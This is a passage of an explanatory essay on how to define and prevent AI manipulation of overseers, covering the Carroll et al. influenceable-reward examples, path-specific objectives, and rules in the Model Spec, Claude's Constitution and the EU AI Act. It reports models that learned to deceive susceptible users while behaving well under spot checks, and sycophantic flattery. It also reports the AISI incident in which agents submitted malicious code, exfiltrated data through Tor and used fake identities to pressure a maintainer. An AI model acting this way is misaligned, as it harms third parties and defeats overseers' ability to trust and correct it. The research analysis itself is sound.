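Suppose there is also gruel, which everybody scores at −100, and that Alice now always orders her favourite food. (The gruel and the figures that follow are mine, but Harms describes the flaw they illustrate.) Perfectly obedient servants give her a local power of about 67 (80 minus 13.3). Now suppose the servants can read her wishes, and that they obey any order that clashes with her wishes but serve gruel when the order matches them.

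In the first half of the formula, Alice orders pizza while the servants see random wishes. Two-thirds of the time the wishes clash with her order and she gets pizza. Otherwise she gets gruel, and the average value is 20. In the second half, her order always matches the wishes, so she always gets gruel, worth −100. Her local power is the difference, 120, which is far more than with the obedient servants. But a real Alice orders what she wants, so she would eat gruel every day. If a powerful AI replaced the servants, it would score highly under the formula for ruining the world for anyone whose instructions reflect their values.

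Deleting the subtracted half creates another problem, because an AI given ambiguous instructions may then fall back on what typical values recommend, which could include gathering power until the ambiguity is resolved. Harms concluded that the formula should be kept only as a cautionary example. He noted that none of the researchers who read his work seemed to have spotted the error, though few had checked the mathematics.

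Harms still aims for corrigibility. He thinks a near miss at corrigibility may be recoverable, while a near miss at human values could be catastrophic. But he has become less confident that trial and error can achieve it. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher who wrote *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, persuaded him that a nearly corrigible AI isn't necessarily a small change away from a corrigible one, because the next improvement might require a very different kind of mind. On Doom Debates, Gillen objected specifically to finding and patching the ways in which an AI is not corrigible. Harms now expects that developers without a good theory will run out of faults they can see long before they have fixed all the real ones.

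Even before the retraction, Harms didn't want anyone to train an AI on his formula. He preferred carefully chosen examples, because people are better at spotting subtle manipulation in a concrete case than at writing an equation for it. Developers would begin with a narrow range of tasks, try to list everything that would count as manipulation there, and train the AI to be passive outside those tasks. His practical proposal therefore also depends on the AI learning to avoid manipulation from examples, and as of the Wiblin interview nobody had tested it with a benchmark, a training run or a paper.

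### What trained models do

The nearest evidence comes from language models trained for other purposes. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small models to win good ratings from users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Other language models played the users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to notice in a spot check.

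Williams and colleagues then tried adding safety training and using other models as judges to filter out bad examples. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

This work is old and used weak models, and simulated users don't show how many real people would be fooled. But a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, within days because it flattered people excessively. The following month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

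Neither case refutes Christiano. A thumbs-up comes from somebody the AI has already influenced, while Christiano asks how the overseer would feel about an action before the AI takes it. The failure of the judges is a bigger problem for his proposal, since using a judge to screen out manipulation is much like predicting whether the overseer would object.

That job also requires the judge to recognise manipulation. Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ChatbotManip*, a collection of simulated conversations labelled by people. When the researchers told a chatbot to manipulate, the human judges found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations. In the other 16%, either the chatbot failed to manipulate or the judges failed to notice, and we can't tell which without a definition of manipulation. Chatbots told only to be persuasive often resorted to gaslighting and stirring up fear.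 Automated detectors, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of the time, were not yet reliable enough for real oversight. Newer models may well do better. The 84% detection rate for deliberate attempts suggests that people share a rough concept that an AI could learn, though we can't infer much from it about borderline cases.

AI agents have also put pressure on a real person without anyone authorising it. On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents had also invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code.

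The institute had run the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to its figures, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents had internet access, and the institute had turned off safeguards that public users would face. It says no harm resulted.

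The maintainer was a third party with no authority over the model, so this wasn't strictly a failure of corrigibility. But the need for the maintainer's approval was an obstacle to the agents, much as an overseer's off switch might be. Christiano's proposal requires an AI to foresee that people would object and to hold back for that reason, and these agents failed to do one or the other.

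## Definitions that allow preferences to change

A workable definition of manipulation has to allow overseers to learn things and want something different as a result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a careful account of why this is hard. It drops the usual assumption that a person has a single fixed reward function.

In their model, a person can be in any of several "cognitive states", which include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same person may therefore score the same action differently in different states, and somebody has to choose which state's scores the AI should pursue.

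### Bob and the conspiracy videos

At each step, an AI can show Bob conspiracy videos or do nothing. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist or keep him one. If the AI does nothing, he goes back to how he was. The original Bob scores the videos at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores the videos at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the AI maximises the total of whatever scores Bob gives at the time. The first round of videos scores -100, because Bob still has his original preferences, but each later round scores 100. After two steps the videos total 0, against 20 for doing nothing. After three they total 100, against 30. Influencing Bob therefore gives the higher total from the third step, even though the AI has never misread what he wants. Recommender systems trained on clicks use roughly this kind of scoring.

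The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose preferences count | Videos at every step | Nothing at any step | What the AI does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 30 | Shows the videos |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 | Nothing |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 | Shows the videos |
| Those Bob would have had under the inaction baseline | −300 | 30 | Nothing |

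Scoring by Bob's final preferences is the most dangerous choice, because the AI can change the preferences it is scored by. Influencing Bob then scores higher even if there is only one step (100 against 10). Carroll and colleagues compare this to the standard way of training language models on human ratings. The raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

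Scoring by Bob's initial preferences looks safer only because he starts out disliking the videos. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when he meets the AI, the AI keeps him that way, and would turn him back if he somehow changed his mind. Asking him for his preferences again from time to time may not help, since by then he would want more videos.

An AI can even change someone's preferences to satisfy the ones they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet. An AI that goes by his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

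### What the inaction baseline can do

The inaction baseline avoids freezing people as they were, and it gives a precise way to say that an AI has influenced someone. Write θ for the person's cognitive state, π for the AI's policy and π₀ for the baseline. The AI influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀),

that is, if the probabilities of the different ways the person might develop are not what they would have been without it. There is an influence incentive if every best policy has this effect. The definition includes side effects, so an AI can influence someone without aiming to.

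This approach measures influence but doesn't distinguish manipulation from advice, because a maths tutor and a cult recruiter both change people from how they would otherwise have been. Choosing the baseline also requires judgement. In an example about a news feed, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Baseline preferences don't reliably tell the AI what to pursue either. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone, so an AI that follows his baseline preferences still pushes him to become one. A stricter rule forbids any policy that changes how a person's preferences develop. Harms's similarity term is a softer version of this constraint. The stricter rule protects Derek, but in most of the examples it leaves the AI with nothing to do.

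Designers could instead make the AI plan only one step ahead. It would then leave the original Bob alone, since the first round of videos has a net negative score. But it would keep feeding videos to a Bob who already likes them, and it would favour clickbait, which people enjoy at first but later resent. Or designers could decide which version of the person is right and use only that version's scores. This requires the knowledge of human values that Armstrong said was needed, and it still doesn't help Derek if the chosen version is the ambitious one.

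The most promising rule requires that every version of a person that could arise find the AI's policy at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome. But any video makes things worse for the original Bob, so the AI does nothing.

Requiring unanimity also gives a veto to people who may never exist. If a tutor could bully a pupil into hating maths, the objections of that hypothetical maths-hating pupil would be enough to rule out ordinary lessons.

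Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules they tried either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They use small invented examples, which prove that each rule can fail but leave open whether a better one exists.

### The same numbers with a different story

Another example gives reason to doubt any rule of this kind. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once nudged, she feels energetic and scores further nudges at 100.

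Every number matches Bob's, and so does every effect of the AI's actions. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the videos. Any rule that looks only at the numbers has to treat the two cases alike, so if those people are right, it must get one of them wrong. (Diana's case isn't entirely comfortable. Perhaps the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone.)

Giving the videos more extreme scores would not solve the problem. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first video at minus a million, but Bob the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores forever.

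A more convincing view is that the model leaves out what makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues partly accept this, but they doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant information from people. One omission seems especially important. The model's reward functions score what happens to Bob but can't directly score the change from one version of Bob to the other, so he has no way to object to how the AI changed him.

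### Taking away the incentive

Designers can try to remove an AI's reason for changing people's preferences without deciding which preferences are right. Researchers find such reasons using causal influence diagrams, which show how one thing affects another. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and colleagues prove that an AI can have an incentive to control something only if a path from its decision to its reward runs through that thing. In a content recommender rewarded for clicks, such a path runs from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to the clicks. If designers instead reward the recommender for the clicks they would predict from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions no longer increases its reward, but it still has a reason to show posts the user would like.

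In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues connect such paths to intention. By their definition, an AI intends an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain reward, so cutting the path also removes the intention. But the AI may still change the user's opinions by accident.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this into a training method. They call parts of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. The AI learns to maximise only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate parts. To calculate these effects, it assumes the delicate parts are as they would have been under some default action, which is the inaction baseline again.

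In one test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but somebody is standing in it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent trained with the new method goes the long way, because its calculation assumes that the person will still be standing there whatever it does. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

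A second test simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Removing the incentive slowed the change in their preferences but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some change, and accurate ones caused more, because users saw their favourite topics more often.

The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say it is hard to prove. It may hold for an overseer who glances at an AI's reports once a week, but it is much less plausible for one who relies on the AI all day to explain things. Wei Dai's example of an honest but slightly mistaken adviser shows how such reliance could lead to harm even if the AI has no incentive to influence the overseer.

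### Can truthfulness do the job?

Nayebi's framework has no separate rule against manipulation. It ranks truthfulness third among the AI's five priorities, after waiting for human approval and keeping the off switch working. It sets the priorities' weights far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule. This guarantee weakens gradually if the AI learns the priorities slightly wrong.

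The truthfulness score covers only what the AI says, so an AI gets a full score if it stays silent or gives a selective report like the one about plane crashes. The formal language describes only states of the world and the AI's observations, so it can't express arguments about what is worth wanting. Nayebi says truthfulness removes the incentive to talk people into pressing the switch for false reasons, but the AI could still mislead them with a selection of true ones.

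One version of the framework, for longer interactions, adds a "control meter" that rises as people lose control. The AI may not take actions expected to leave the meter higher than doing nothing would. The meter could cover persuasion, but the designer sets how far each action raises it, and so would have to decide which persuasive messages raise it.

The proof that people benefit also assumes a vigilant overseer, who shuts the AI down whenever letting it act would be worse in expectation. The overseer must infer this from the AI's message and an understanding of how the AI chooses its messages. Someone who could do that would not be misled by a selective report. Truthfulness can substitute for non-manipulation if the overseer can interpret true statements that well, but most overseers will not be able to.

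### Judging how the change came about

If we can't distinguish Bob from Diana by the numbers, perhaps we can by how each of them changed. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that people's values can change in legitimate or illegitimate ways. An AI should not cause illegitimate changes, but it would also fail if it kept people exactly as they were, because that would prevent legitimate changes.

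Ammann judges whether a change in values is legitimate by the process that produced it, whatever the new values are. In Ammann's examples, Daniel suspects that he is missing something in jazz, listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what makes Elsa's change illegitimate. Ammann proposes that the difference is self-determination, meaning how far people direct the change themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, who comes to love jazz after a recommender system plays one video after another, is somewhere in between.

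This is similar to requiring the change itself to be corrigible, and it has the same weakness, which is that an influence can leave someone able to stop it while removing any wish to. An overseer whose AI tells them only carefully chosen truths can end the conversation at any time, but has no reason to, because they don't know what the AI left out. Whether that counts as self-determination depends on how much a person has to know about the process. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and doesn't claim that it settles such cases.

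An AI could also consult the person. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about what they want to want and about how their preferences form. Elsa might have been happy to become a jazz lover, but not through a cult. An AI could learn such preferences without a general definition of manipulation, and they would supply much of what Bob's reward functions leave out. But an AI could also influence these preferences, and few people have views on methods of persuasion they have never imagined.

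### What developers and the law forbid

Meanwhile, companies and lawmakers have had to write rules on manipulation. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the original defaults for how its models should behave. Taken literally, that prohibits a lot of advice. A later announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes the aim as helping people make their own best decisions while avoiding "steering users with an agenda".

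That wording would cover an AI that picks true statements to shift its overseer's values, provided somebody can detect the agenda. It would not cover Dai's adviser, which has no agenda. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* also commits OpenAI to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The commitment doesn't define either term, so OpenAI has to judge which uses qualify.

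*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, defines manipulation as trying to influence beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may offer evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but it may not offer bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses. This definition leaves more of the judgement to the model, which has to decide what is legitimate or relevant in each case.

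A separate rule against deception addresses selected truths more directly. It forbids Claude to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so it clearly covers the case of the traveller put off flying by reports of real plane crashes. But some selection is unavoidable, and Anthropic allows it when it doesn't mislead. If somebody's pet has died of a preventable illness, for example, Claude shouldn't claim nothing could have been done, but it can emphasise that things look clearer in hindsight.

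The rule therefore wouldn't cover an AI that shifts its overseer's values without creating a false belief, as Armstrong's valet could when teaching the billionaire about charities. Anthropic also tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views. Those instructions might cover the valet's behavior, if the model can tell what a balanced lesson would be.

In the European Union, regulators and courts have to decide what counts as manipulation. As Franklin and colleagues describe, the 2021 draft of Article 5 of the AI Act would have banned subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. Article 5(1)(a) of the Act adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it applies if distorting behaviour is either the aim or the effect. But the technique must also appreciably impair someone's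 ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines place lawful persuasion outside the ban, so courts must distinguish it from manipulation.

A court could treat a misleading selection of true statements as a deceptive technique. It would then have to work out what the overseer would otherwise have decided, which again requires the inaction baseline. The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. An overseer who gradually stops wanting to correct an AI may suffer no identifiable harm for years, and no single conversation may have mattered much. The ban also doesn't apply if the overseer's values have shifted but they haven't yet made a different decision.
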